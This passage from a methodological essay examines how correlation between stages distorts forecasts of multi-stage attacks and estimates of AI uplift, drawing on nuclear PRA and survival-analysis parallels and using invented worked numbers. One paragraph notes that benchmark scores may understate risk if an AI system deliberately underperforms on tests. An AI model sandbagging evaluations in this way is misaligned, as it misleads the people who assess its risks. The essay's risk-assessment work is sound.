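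The true chance is about 49 times the product of the unconditional rates. The table follows 100,000 of these attackers through the chain and shows where the difference comes from.

| Attackers who have passed | Skilled | Others | Total | Share who are skilled | Conditional stage probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no stage yet | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 | 10% | |
| planning | 8,000 | 9,000 | 17,000 | 47% | 0.17 |
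| acquisition | 6,400 | 900 | 7,300 | 88% | 0.43 |
| production | 5,120 | 90 | 5,210 | 98% | 0.71 |
| deployment | 4,096 | 9 | 4,105 | 99.8% | 0.79 |

Each conditional stage probability is the total in its row divided by the total in the row above. The four probabilities multiply to 0.041, as the chain rule requires.

Nobody in this population gets better as the attack goes on. A skilled attacker has a 0.8 chance of success at deployment, the same as at planning. The conditional probabilities rise because unskilled attackers drop out, until 98% of those who reach deployment are skilled. Someone answering the deployment question should estimate the chance for that remaining group, which is 0.79, even though that number would be far too high for the population as a whole.

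Forecasters can easily picture the wrong group of attackers. A forecaster who thinks of a typical attacker will answer 0.1 for every stage, because nine in ten attackers have that chance of success, and the product will be 0.0001, about 410 times too low. Murray and colleagues cite research that found a similar habit in experts, who tend to report the most likely value of an uncertain quantity instead of its average.

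For two stages, a short formula gives the size of the error. Let p₁ and p₂ be one attacker's own chances of passing each stage, which vary from attacker to attacker. Then:

P(both stages) = average of p₁ × average of p₂ + covariance of p₁ and p₂

The covariance is positive when attackers who are good at one stage tend to be good at the other. In the invented population, the covariance is 0.0441 and the product of the averages is 0.0289. Their sum, 0.073, matches the 7,300 attackers in the table who passed acquisition.

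The error grows with the number of stages. The product is too low by a factor of 2.5 after two stages, 11 after three and 49 after four. Splitting the same stages more finely also increases the error, even if the attackers stay the same. Suppose a forecaster splits each stage into two equally hard halves, which skilled attackers pass with probability 0.894 (the square root of 0.8) and the others with probability 0.316. The true chance of completing the chain is still 0.041. But the unconditional rate for each half is 0.374, and multiplying eight of these gives 0.0004, which is too low by a factor of 107.

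A different mix of attackers would give a smaller factor. If half the attackers were skilled, the product would be five times too low. If one in ten were skilled but passed each stage only 30% of the time, it would be about four times too low. Nobody knows the true mix for any real kind of attack, so the factor of 49 is only an illustration. But an error of four or five times is as large as many of the uplifts that forecasters hope to measure. The error occurs in both arms, so its effect on the uplift itself is a separate question.

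### What the unconditional rates can establish

Someone who knows only the four unconditional rates cannot work out the true chance from them, but can put limits on it. If the rates are p₁ to p₄:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ − 3) ≤ P(all four stages) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄)

The upper limit holds because anyone who passes every stage has passed the hardest one. The lower limit comes from adding up the failures. If 10% of attackers fail each of the four stages, at most 40% fail somewhere, so at least 60% complete the chain.

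If 17% of attackers would pass each of four stages, the chance of passing all four can be anywhere from 0 to 0.17. It is 0.17 if the same 17% pass every stage. It is 0 if everyone who passes one stage fails another, which is possible because four separate groups of 17% make up only 68% of attackers. Multiplying the four rates gives 0.0008, which is very close to the bottom of this range and about 200 times lower than the top.

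The range is much narrower when the stages are easy. With four rates of 0.9, the chance of completing the chain lies between 0.6 and 0.9, and the product is 0.66, so correlation could make the true chance at most about 1.4 times the product. Forecasters can multiply unconditional rates fairly safely when most attackers pass every stage, but people don't need a chain to understand those attacks.

Testing the same people on more than one stage tightens the limits on the probability of completing the whole chain. If 7.3% of them passed both planning and acquisition, for example, the upper limit would fall from 0.17 to 0.073. A trial with different people at each stage could not lower the limit this way, however large it was.

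Tests of AI systems also show that the average number of steps completed is a poor guide to how often a system finishes the whole chain. Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5.5, a model that OpenAI released in April 2026, completed on average 22 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. That average is consistent with 69% of runs finishing, if the rest failed at the start, or with none finishing, if every run stopped after step 22. In fact, two of the ten runs finished.

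### When a forecaster is unsure about every stage at once

Stages can also be correlated in a forecaster's mind when all the attackers are alike. Suppose a forecaster thinks a certain attack is equally likely to be easy, so that attackers pass each stage with probability 0.9, or hard, so that they pass each stage with probability 0.1. The forecaster should then answer 0.5 for each stage, and multiplying four such answers gives 0.06.

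Attackers complete the chain with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.66 if the attack is easy and 0.0001 if it is hard. The two cases are equally likely, so the correct overall probability is 0.33, more than five times the product of the average stage probabilities.

The chain rule gives the same result if the forecaster learns from each stage. An attacker's success at planning is evidence that the attack is easy, and it should raise the forecaster's confidence in that view from 50% to 90%. The forecaster should then give acquisition a probability of 0.82. The same reasoning gives 0.89 for production and 0.90 for deployment, and 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.90 is 0.33. A forecaster who answers 0.5 every time is ignoring the condition that the earlier stages succeeded.

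The arithmetic is the same as for the mixed population, but more research on the attack would settle whether it is easy, whereas a census of attackers would settle how many of them are skilled. Shared uncertainty also makes the attackers' outcomes correlated. If ten attackers try an attack that is either easy or hard for all of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is 50%, because the result depends on which view is right. Treating the ten as independent attempts with a 0.33 chance each would give 98%. The expected number of successes is 3.3 in both calculations, so an estimate of expected harm would not reveal the mistake.

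Nuclear engineers call this problem the state-of-knowledge correlation, which Apostolakis and Kaplan described in 1981. Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, explains that it arises when engineers estimate the failure rates of similar components from the same data, so that an error in one estimate also affects the others. Suppose an accident happens only if two identical pumps both fail, and the engineer thinks their failure rate is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.019 (invented figures). Multiplying the average rate, 0.01, by itself gives a 0.0001 chance that both fail. But whichever rate is right applies to both pumps, so the chance is 0.00018, nearly twice as high.

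Choi treats this as a separate problem from common-cause failures, in which a real link connects the pumps, such as bad maintenance by one crew. In the state-of-knowledge case, the pumps can be independent, and the link is in what the engineer knows about them. A forecast of an attack chain can have both problems. Skill that helps an attacker at every stage is a common cause, while a forecaster's doubt about whether the whole attack is feasible is a state-of-knowledge correlation.

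According to Choi, ignoring the correlation makes the estimate of average risk too low and makes it look more certain than it is. It can also cause errors when analysts simplify a model, because they usually drop any combination of failures whose calculated frequency falls below some cutoff. A combination may fall below the cutoff only because they multiplied correlated numbers as though they were independent. An analyst of attack chains who multiplied this way and discarded every route with a calculated chance below 1 in 1,000 would discard the invented population's chain, which succeeds 41 times in 1,000.

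In the nuclear industry, an American engineering standard requires analysts to allow for the correlation when it is significant, and in every case at the standard's most demanding level. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the NRC, has an appendix on the subject. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, wrote companion guidance. As Choi summarises it, analysts should either run a full simulation that includes the correlation or show that none of the combinations of events that contribute most to the risk contains events with shared data.

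The effect in reactor studies is often small, and many analysts have found almost no difference between the full simulation and the simple calculation. Choi gives two reasons. The risk of a damaged core comes from many different combinations of failures, and only some of those combinations contain similar components. Plants also collect data on their own equipment, so fewer estimates rest on shared data.

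Neither reason offers much reassurance to someone forecasting an attack. An attack chain is a single combination of events that must all happen, and a forecaster often judges all four stages from the same general impression of how hard such attacks are. There are no records of successful attacks to use in place of plant data. But the second reason suggests that it would help to base each stage's estimate on separate evidence. If the production estimate came from a laboratory trial and the acquisition estimate from a test of sellers' screening, an error in one would not imply an error in the other.

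In forecasts about AI, one source of error affects every stage. SaferAI's estimates all depend on benchmark scores, which can be too low because the testers did not try hard enough to draw out the system's abilities, or because the system deliberately underperformed. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh every other parameter once a risk model includes it, because it would make all the risk estimates too low together.

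Suppose, as an invented example, that tests suggest attackers with an AI system pass each of four stages with probability 0.3, but there is a one in five chance that the tests missed something and the true figure is 0.6 for every stage. The average for each stage is 0.36, and multiplying the four averages gives 0.017 for the whole attack. The correct answer is 0.8 × 0.3⁴ + 0.2 × 0.6⁴ = 0.032, almost twice as much. Four-fifths of this comes from the case where the tests were wrong.

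Critics of multi-stage forecasts call underestimates of this sort the "multiple-stage fallacy", though people still disagree about how often forecasters commit it.

### When the product is too high

Correlation can also push the product up. Suppose two experts consider a chain of two stages, planning and production. Expert A thinks planning is easy and production is hard, and answers 0.9 and 0.1. Expert B thinks the opposite and answers 0.1 and 0.9. Each of them puts the chance of completing both stages at 0.09. If the organisers average the answers for each stage, they get 0.5 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.25, almost three times the chance that both experts gave.

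The experts agree that the attack is hard but disagree about which stage makes it hard. Averaging by stage combines A's optimism about planning with B's optimism about production, so neither stage looks like much of a bottleneck. Multiplying the two stage averages gives 0.25. The covariance between the experts' answers is −0.16, so the average of their products is only 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. The organisers can avoid the error by multiplying each expert's answers and then averaging the products.

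The same method also works when an optimist answers 0.9 for all four stages and a pessimist answers 0.1. Averaging their answers at each stage and then multiplying gives 0.06, while multiplying each expert's answers and then averaging gives 0.33. Averaging by stage can therefore give too low an estimate when experts disagree about how hard the attack is, and too high an estimate when they disagree about where the difficulty lies. Organisers who multiply first don't need to know which kind of disagreement they have.

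This procedure assumes that each expert might be right about the whole attack, which is questionable if A is an expert on planning and B on production. The organisers might then prefer A's answer on planning and B's on production, which here gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If each expert is instead right only about the stage they consider hard, the answer is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Averaging can't show which of 0.81, 0.09 and 0.01 is right, so the experts need to explain their reasons to each other before anyone combines their estimates.

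Some organisers use geometric means, which give the same result whether the experts' answers are averaged before or after the stages are multiplied. The geometric mean of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.3, and two stages at 0.3 again give 0.09. But for the optimist and the pessimist, the geometric mean over four stages is 0.3⁴, or 0.008, about 40 times lower than the arithmetic average of 0.33. If there is an even chance that the optimist is right, an attacker has at least a 33% chance of completing the chain, so 0.008 is far too low. A geometric mean makes sense only if the organisers think both experts have exaggerated and the truth lies between them.

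Multiplying can also make an attack look too likely, if attackers who are good at one stage tend to be poor at another. Suppose half of a population has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at planning and a 0.1 chance at production, and the other half has the reverse. The unconditional rates are both 0.5, which multiply to 0.25, but the true chance of passing both stages is 0.09. A deadline for the whole chain can have a similar effect, since a month spent on planning is a month less for production. But money and general competence help at nearly every stage, so for real attackers the correlation is more likely to be positive.

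At an OR gate, ignoring correlation has the opposite effect and makes success look too likely. Suppose a stage has two routes, and the invented attackers pass each route at their usual rates, 0.8 for the skilled and 0.1 for the rest. Combining the unconditional rates as if the routes were independent gives 1 − 0.83² = 0.31. The true chance of succeeding by at least one route is 0.27, because the people who fail one route are mostly the same people who would fail the other. Murray and colleagues assume that alternative routes are independent, so the probabilities in those parts of their model are slightly too high if attackers differ in skill.

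### Ways of allowing for correlation

There are several remedies, and the table shows what four of them give for the invented population, where the right answer is 0.041.

| Method | Chance of completing the chain |
|---|---|
| Multiply the unconditional rates (no remedy) | 0.0008 |
| Condition each stage only on passing the one before | 0.013 |
| Link the stages with a copula fitted to pairs of stages | 0.028 |
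| Estimate each skill tier separately and average last | 0.041 |
| Add skill to a network as a common cause | 0.041 |

Murray and colleagues used a shorter wording with their experts, which conditions only on the previous stage. If an expert takes it to include people who would have failed an earlier stage, the probability in the invented population is 0.43 for each stage after the first, and the product is about a third of the true figure. The shorter wording corrects most of the error, but the longer wording is still worth using to avoid the remaining factor of three.

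The simplest complete remedy is to estimate by skill tier. The forecaster answers the stage questions separately for skilled attackers and for the others, multiplies within each tier, and then averages the results, weighted by tier size. This also makes the questions easier, because within a tier the answer stays the same from stage to stage and the forecaster does not have to work out which attackers are left.

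The tiers do not have to be perfect. Suppose the skilled tier contains two equal groups, one that passes each stage with probability 0.95 and one that does so with probability 0.65. A forecaster who uses the average, 0.8, gets 0.41 for the tier's chance of passing every stage, while the true figure is 0.50. That estimate is too low by a factor of 1.2, which is far better than an error of a factor of 49.

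Splitting attackers into tiers has two weak points. First, the forecaster has to estimate how many attackers belong to each tier, and the result is almost proportional to the skilled share. If 5% of the invented attackers were skilled, the chance of success would be 0.021, and if 20% were, it would be 0.082. Second, a tier may include people who don't belong in it, which matters when the question is about novices only. If one supposed novice in a hundred really had the skilled attackers' abilities, that person would account for about 98% of the novices' successes, and multiplying the tier's average rates would give a figure about 32 times too low. A study of novices therefore needs to check whether its best performers are really novices.

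SaferAI partly used this remedy. Each of its cyber scenarios covers only one level of attacker, so its experts never had to judge a mixture of amateurs and professionals. Attackers at the same level still differ, and so do targets, since a company with poor security is easier to attack at several stages. SaferAI reported each scenario separately, so it did not need to average across levels or decide what share of attackers belongs to each.

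Another way is to draw the common cause in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a probability and arrows show which events influence others. In the invented example, the forecaster would add a box for skill, with an arrow to each of the four stages. The network needs nine numbers, which are the share of skilled attackers and two success rates for each stage. It gives the same answer as the tiers, but it can also be used to infer skill from an attacker's success at a stage. If a defender sees that an attacker has passed planning, the probability that the attacker is skilled rises from 10% to 47%, which raises the chance of passing acquisition to 43%.

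SaferAI built its cyber models as Bayesian networks, but it is a little unclear whether they include a common cause for skill. Murray and colleagues describe common causes as an option and say they left them out of the cyber example for simplicity, but later in the same paper they say that common causes do represent shared influences such as attacker skill. The published cyber network helps explain this. The shared influence on its stages is the benchmark score of the attacker's AI system, and skill enters only because the scenario fixes the level of attacker. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their network cannot calculate the chance of passing one tactic given success at another, apart from the sequence they asked about.

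The benchmark score can represent only the part of the correlation that comes from the AI system. A more capable system might help at several stages, so a forecaster who is unsure how capable the system is can keep those stages linked by drawing one score for the whole chain. The baseline arm has no AI system, so the score cannot account for why some attackers do better than others. SaferAI also uses two benchmarks, each for different stages. A system that does well on one is likely to do well on the other, so a forecaster who is unsure about both scores would need to link them too.

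A copula is useful when the forecaster believes that stages are correlated but cannot say why. It is a function that combines separate probabilities into one joint distribution without changing any of them. The most common kind treats each attacker as having a hidden score for each stage, drawn from a normal distribution, and passing the stage if the score is in the top 17%. The forecaster chooses how strongly the scores are correlated.

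A copula with a correlation of about 0.54 between the hidden scores gives the right chance of passing any two stages in the invented population, 0.073. It gives 0.028 for passing all four, which is two-thirds of the true figure. The estimate is too low because the population includes a small group who are good at everything, and a normal distribution does not capture that group even when it matches every pair of stages. With a correlation of 0.3, the estimate for all four stages would be 0.010. Forecasters usually have no data for choosing the correlation, so most would find it easier to defend a guess about how many attackers are skilled. SaferAI mentions copulas but did not use them.

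The last remedy, SaferAI's rule of using one expert's answers throughout each run of its simulation, is the only one that addresses disagreement between experts. For experts A and B, it gives an average of 0.09, whereas drawing each stage's answer from a random expert would give 0.25. The method works only if the same experts answer every question, as they did for Murray and colleagues. It could not be used if each expert answered only a random handful of questions, as some did in FRI's study of extinction risk.

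SaferAI chooses among its experts with equal probability, although some seem to judge their own uncertainty better than others. An expert whose answer is far from the group's has some reason to give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern and found correlations from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. These correlations are a weak basis for giving some experts more weight, because they measure agreement with the group, and the whole group could be wrong.

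Using one expert at a time still misses how each expert's own uncertainty is correlated across stages. Once the benchmark score is fixed, the simulation appears to draw a separate value for every stage from that expert's ranges. An expert who thinks the whole attack is either easy or hard, but is not sure which, would give wide ranges for all four stages, and the simulation would then combine a high value for one stage with a low value for another. For the forecaster split between 0.9 and 0.1, this would again give an average of 0.06 instead of 0.33. One way to avoid this is to ask such experts for two complete sets of answers, one for each view, and for the probability that each view is right.

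The method is weaker still when one language model plays all the experts, as in eight of SaferAI's nine scenarios. The estimates from its five simulated experts varied less than those from the human experts. This could reflect justified certainty, or it could mean that the five estimates were not independent. If the model is wrong about how hard a kind of attack is, it is probably wrong in all five roles, and choosing between them at random will not reveal the error.

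### Different treatments for cyber and biology

In one paper, Anterola and colleagues treat correlation differently for cyberattacks and biological attacks. For cyberattacks, they state that they neglect correlation between stages, and they do not make the conditional stage probabilities depend on the attacker's skill.

Multiplying the stage probabilities gives the right answer if each one is truly conditional on success at every earlier stage, because such probabilities already include the correlation. For the invented population, multiplying 0.17, 0.43, 0.71 and 0.79 gives the exact answer without any mention of skill. But if analysts take each stage's success rate from a separate source and merely label it conditional, the result is too low even though the formula is correct.

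The error from multiplying correlated stages is limited in the cyber case. The stage probabilities borrowed from SaferAI are for a single level of attacker, so they already exclude much of the variation in skill. The harm estimate for those attackers also relies on complete runs on the simulated network instead of the product of the stage probabilities. An AI system that finishes a run has passed every step, so the result already reflects any correlation between the steps.

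Correlation between different kinds of attack does not cause the same problem. Anterola and colleagues add up the expected harm from ten kinds, and they note that credentials stolen in one attack can start another. Expected values can be added even when events are correlated, so these links make the sum wrong only if the same loss is counted under two kinds of attack, or if the estimate for one kind leaves out the help it gets from another.

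For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues make every stage probability depend on the attacker's tier as well as on the earlier stages. They reason that laboratory stages require the same hands-on skill, so a team that has passed one is more likely to pass the next. Conditioning on the tier is meant to account for this correlation. This is the better of the two treatments, and it matters more for biological attacks because no test yet measures a whole biological attack chain the way the simulated network does for cyberattacks.

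But sorting attackers into tiers accounts only for differences between tiers. Two teams with the same qualifications can differ widely in laboratory skill, and a forecaster would still have to picture the better one when answering the later questions. Anterola and colleagues leave open whether experts' answers would capture this, though they suspect it depends on the tier. They could not check because nobody has yet collected the estimates. Their four tiers and six stages would require 24 conditional probabilities for each arm, plus the share of attackers in each tier to produce a single figure.

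## Does correlation understate or overstate the uplift?

Multiplying unconditional stage rates underestimates the probability of an attack in both arms. Uplift here means the ratio between the two probabilities, so the errors cancel only if both estimates are too low by the same factor.

In the invented population, where one attacker in ten is skilled, multiplying the stage success rates gives an estimate about 49 times too low without AI. If the estimate were only 10 times too low with AI, the forecaster would still underestimate the chance of success in both cases, but would overestimate the uplift almost fivefold.

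### Three kinds of help

Consider three hypothetical AI systems. A planning aid raises unskilled attackers' chance of passing the planning stage from 0.1 to 0.8 and changes nothing else. A beginner's coach raises their chance of passing each stage from 0.1 to 0.4. An expert's assistant raises skilled attackers' chance of passing each stage from 0.8 to 0.9 but doesn't help unskilled attackers.

The planning aid raises the whole population's chance of completing the chain from 0.04105 to 0.04168, which is 1.015 times as high. Skilled attackers still complete it with probability 0.4096, and the others' chance rises from 0.0001 to 0.8 × 0.1³ = 0.0008. Multiplying the unconditional rates overstates the uplift as 0.8/0.17, or 4.7, because the aid raises the rate for planning from 0.17 to 0.8 and leaves the other three rates alone.

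| AI system | Chance, multiplied rates | True chance | Uplift, multiplied rates | True uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0008 | 0.0411 | | |
| Planning aid | 0.0039 | 0.0417 | 4.7 | 1.015 |
| Beginner's coach | 0.0375 | 0.0640 | 45 | 1.56 |
| Expert's assistant | 0.0010 | 0.0657 | 1.26 | 1.60 |

The coach raises the unconditional rate from 0.17 to 0.44 at every stage, so multiplying the ratios across the four stages gives an estimated uplift of (0.44/0.17)⁴, or about 45 times. The assistant raises the rate only to 0.18, which gives (0.18/0.17)⁴, or 1.26 times. But the two add almost the same number of successful attacks. A regulator who saw only the multiplied rates would restrict the coach urgently and probably ignore the assistant.

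The errors come from giving each type of attacker the wrong weight. True uplift is the average of each type's uplift, weighted by that type's share of the attacks that would have succeeded without AI. Skilled attackers account for 99.8% of those attacks, and the planning aid doesn't change their chance of finishing. It multiplies unskilled attackers' chance by 8, but their weight is only 0.2%, so the average uplift is 1.015. Multiplying unconditional rates instead weights each type by its share of the people who would pass each stage considered alone. Unskilled attackers make up 53% of those people, so the estimated uplift is 0.47 × 1 + 0.53 × 8 = 4.7.

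The coach multiplies the unskilled attackers' chance of finishing by 4⁴ = 256, which raises the total by more than half even though their weight is 0.2%.

### A rule, and where it breaks

The three systems suggest that multiplying unconditional rates overstates uplift when AI mainly helps weak attackers and understates it when AI mainly helps strong ones.

Helping weak attackers usually shrinks the error in the AI arm because it makes attackers more alike, while helping strong ones makes them less alike and increases the error. The error depends on the ratio between attackers' chances. If AI multiplied everybody's chance at every stage by 1.1, taking skilled attackers from 0.8 to 0.88 and the others from 0.1 to 0.11, the errors in the two arms would cancel, and both methods would give an uplift of 1.46.

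But helping weak attackers does not always make them more alike. Suppose all the attackers are novices who pass each of four stages with probability 0.1, and one in ten is very good at using AI, which raises their probability to 0.8 at every stage. The average rate rises from 0.1 to 0.17, so multiplying gives an uplift of 1.7⁴, or 8.4. The true uplift is about 410. Multiplying understates the uplift by a factor of 49, even though AI helped only weak attackers, because AI itself created the difference in ability. This could easily happen in a study of novices.

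The rule also fails if people who are weak at one stage are strong at another. Suppose half the attackers pass planning with probability 0.9 and production with probability 0.1, while the other half have the reverse. If AI raises the poor planners' chance of passing planning from 0.1 to 0.9, multiplying gives an uplift of 1.8. The true uplift is 5, because the poor planners are good at production.

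A forecaster's uncertainty about how hard an attack is can produce the same errors even when all the attackers are alike. Suppose the forecaster thinks a four-stage attack is equally likely to be easy, with a 0.9 chance of success at each stage, or hard, with a 0.1 chance. The forecaster expects AI to raise the 0.1 to 0.5 and leave the 0.9 unchanged. Multiplying the average rates for each stage gives an uplift of 3.8. The forecaster's beliefs imply an uplift of only 1.1, because most of the successes come from the easy case, where AI makes no difference.

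Nobody can yet say which pattern fits real attackers. In SaferAI's cyber models, AI did not consistently help either amateurs or professionals more. Anterola and colleagues assume in their cyber model that AI raises the chance of success for the three least capable of five attacker tiers. Under the rule, this would lead to an overstatement, which they avoid by estimating each kind of attack separately and adding up the extra harm.

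### Why a stage's ratio is not AI's effect on that stage

A forecaster who multiplies the conditional stage probabilities in each arm avoids this problem. It arises when someone treats the ratio between the arms at a single stage as AI's effect on that stage. The table follows 100,000 attackers without AI and 100,000 with the planning aid.

| Stage | Passed, without AI | Passed, with AI | Conditional probability, without AI | Conditional probability, with AI | Ratio |
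|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 17,000 | 80,000 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 4.71 |
| Acquisition | 7,300 | 13,600 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Production | 5,210 | 5,840 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Deployment | 4,105 | 4,168 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The conditional probability of passing acquisition falls from 0.43 to 0.17 with AI, although nobody became worse at acquisition. Without AI, 17,000 attackers pass planning, and 43% of them pass acquisition. With AI, the same 17,000 pass planning, along with another 63,000 who are all unskilled and of whom 10% pass acquisition. In total, 7,300 + 6,300 = 13,600 of the 80,000 pass acquisition, or 17%.

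A stage where AI makes no difference to anyone therefore contributes a factor of 1 only if the same mix of attackers reaches it in both arms. A forecaster who correctly answers 0.43 for acquisition without AI, and knows that the planning aid is useless for acquisition, will naturally answer 0.43 for the AI arm too. If they also repeat their baseline answers for production and deployment, they estimate the chance of success with AI as 0.80 × 0.43 × 0.71 × 0.79 = 0.19, about 4.6 times the true chance, and the uplift as 4.7. Conditional questions are meant to prevent this mistake, but forecasters can still make it when answering them. The survey's instructions should explain why an AI answer below the baseline answer can be right.

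The coach quadruples the unskilled attackers' chance at every stage and lowers nobody's, yet the ratios for production and deployment are 0.73 and 0.75. With the assistant, the ratio for acquisition is 1.16, even though the assistant multiplied the skilled attackers' chance by only 1.125 and left the others' unchanged.

Dividing uplift among stages by the logarithms of these ratios also gives unusable results. For the planning aid, planning's share of the uplift would be about 10,000%, and the other three stages would have large negative shares. The arithmetic is consistent, but the shares don't help anyone decide where to put a safeguard. The method works only if the same mix of attackers reaches each stage in both arms, or if the shares are calculated separately for each skill tier.

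### The same problem in medical trials

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they compare survivors. A randomised trial starts with two similar groups, but if the treatment affects who survives, the survivors in the two groups are no longer similar. The usual measure in such trials, the hazard ratio, compares the two groups' death rates among people still alive at a given time. Being still alive corresponds to having passed every stage so far.

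Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, work through an invented trial in which an undiscovered gene puts half the patients at high risk. The treatment halves everybody's death rate at all times, so the hazard ratio is 0.5 within each group. By time 5, high-risk patients make up 27% of the survivors in the treated arm but 12% in the control arm, because the treatment has kept more of them alive. Comparing all survivors at that point gives a hazard ratio of about 0.70, so the treatment seems to be wearing off. The planning aid likewise raises the share of weak attackers at the acquisition stage by helping more of them get that far.

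The combined ratio can even fall outside the ratios for every subgroup. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) describes a hypothetical breast cancer trial in which the treatment halves the hazard both for patients who have another illness and for those who do not. The ratio for all patients moves away from 0.5 as the trial goes on.

Epidemiologists use the term "truncation by death" for a related problem, which arises when researchers want to measure something that only survivors have, such as quality of life a year after treatment. Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki (2026), in *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework*, explain that comparing the survivors in the two arms means comparing different kinds of people. One remedy is to estimate the effect only for "always-survivors", who would live with or without the treatment. If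 the planning aid never makes anyone fail, its always-survivors are the 17,000 attackers who would have passed planning without it. Their chance of passing acquisition is 0.43 in both arms, which correctly shows that the aid has no effect at that stage. But no trial can identify these people without strong assumptions, since each participant is in only one arm. The estimate would also leave out the people who reached the later stages because of AI, and a forecast of attacks has to include them.

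Fertility treatment is the closest medical parallel, because patients have to pass through several stages before a birth. *Study design flaws and statistical challenges in evaluating fertility treatments* (Wilkinson and Stocking, 2021) discusses a genetic test that doctors use to select embryos. The test can look better than ordinary selection if researchers count births per embryo transfer, but no better if they count births per treatment cycle started, because it makes a transfer less likely. A treatment could improve its birth rate per transfer just by stopping the patients with the poorest prospects from reaching that stage.

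An AI system could appear to help attackers with one stage when it has only removed weak attackers at an earlier one. Suppose a system misleads unskilled planners and halves their chance of passing planning, from 0.1 to 0.05. The conditional probability of passing acquisition then rises from 0.43 to 0.55, even though the system gave no help with acquisition.

Wilkinson and Stocking recommend counting outcomes per person randomised, and randomising people as close as possible to the treatment under study. To measure AI's effect on acquisition, organisers could wait until people had passed planning without AI, then randomly assign half of them to use it. The two halves would be comparable, and in the invented population the planning aid would correctly show no effect on acquisition.

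The problem may be minor in trials where most people survive, but in an attack chain nearly everybody drops out. In the invented population, 83% fail at planning and 96% fail somewhere. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* (Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2025) simulated trials with a hidden risk factor that multiplied the hazard by ten. When fewer than 15% of participants had the event, the bias in the yearly estimates never exceeded 18% (measured on the logarithm of the hazard ratio). The paper also cites a review of 27 large trials that found no sign of a systematic bias of this kind. But when events were common and the risk factor was extremely strong, a harmful treatment could look protective for part of the simulated trial.

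The ratios themselves can also be defended. Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher (2025), in *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data*, argue that hazards have a causal meaning if researchers compare them over the whole course of a trial instead of at one moment. The standard survival curve is a product of conditional probabilities, like the overall probability of an attack chain. Bartlett and colleagues also accept the hazard ratio as a fact about populations. The 0.40 for acquisition is such a fact. A seller who screens orders would see more than four times as many attackers, each much less likely to succeed, and might want to plan for that. Both groups favour converting the results to overall probabilities, and Beyersmann and colleagues say that nobody disputes the causal meaning of probabilities counted from randomisation.

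### Why early uplift need not last

Counting all attackers from the start avoids the survivor problem, but uplift partway through the chain can still differ greatly from uplift at the end. For each stage, the table gives the share of all attackers who have passed that stage and every earlier one, as a ratio between the arms.

| Passed every stage up to | Planning aid | Beginner's coach | Expert's assistant |
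|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.71 | 2.59 | 1.06 |
| Acquisition | 1.86 | 2.85 | 1.23 |
| Production | 1.12 | 2.09 | 1.42 |
| Deployment | 1.015 | 1.56 | 1.60 |

A perfectly run trial of the planning aid that stopped after acquisition would show that AI multiplied success by 1.86. That result would be accurate but a poor guide to attacks, because the 6,300 extra people who pass acquisition are all unskilled and only 63 of them complete the chain. A forecaster who applied the 1.86 to the whole chain would be assuming that the extra people do as well in the later stages as those who would have passed acquisition without AI.

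Early results can also be too reassuring. The assistant's uplift is only 1.06 after planning, which would be hard to distinguish from no effect in a trial, but its final uplift is higher than the coach's.

Fertility researchers face this problem when they use an early result, such as the number of eggs collected, in place of births. Wilkinson and Stocking argue that researchers can abandon a treatment designed to produce more eggs if it doesn't produce them, but that more eggs do not prove there will be more babies. Forecasters can rely on the second point more safely than the first, because a failed early test rules out uplift only if AI could help solely through the stage tested. A general-purpose AI system might fail to improve planning and still help with production.

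### What to report instead

The main figures should be the chance of completing the whole chain in each arm, and the ratio and difference between those chances. The denominator should be everyone who started, as in question 10 of the model set.

If forecasters want to show where AI matters, they can report the share of all starters who have passed each stage in each arm. Readers can then see the planning aid's large lead disappear, and separate figures for each skill tier, with the tier's size, show why. Forecasters should still publish the conditional probabilities so that others can check the multiplication, but they should not present the ratios between arms as AI's effect on each stage.

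The ratio and the difference are both necessary because nobody knows how many attackers are skilled. If 1% of attackers were skilled instead of 10%, the coach would multiply the chance of success by 7.0 instead of 1.56, but the increase in that chance would only go from 2.3 to 2.5 percentage points. The assistant would still multiply the chance of success by about 1.6, but the increase would fall from 2.5 percentage points to 0.25.

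## How are forecasts on a chain scored?

A scoring rule compares the probability given for each stage with what happened and produces a number for how wrong the forecast was. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if forecasters get the best average score by giving the probability they believe, and strictly proper if any other answer scores worse on average.

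Some natural-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, the honest answer of 17% scores 0.72 on average, while an answer of 5% scores 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

The two most common strictly proper rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, use both as their opening examples. If p is the forecast and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not:

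Brier score = (p − y)²

Logarithmic score = ln p if the event happens, and ln(1 − p) if it does not

Lower Brier scores are better, whereas higher logarithmic scores are better, up to a maximum of zero. Someone who believes the probability is b but answers p expects a Brier score of b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p². Its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − b), so it is lowest at p = b. The expected logarithmic score, b ln p + (1 − b) ln(1 − p), is also best at p = b.

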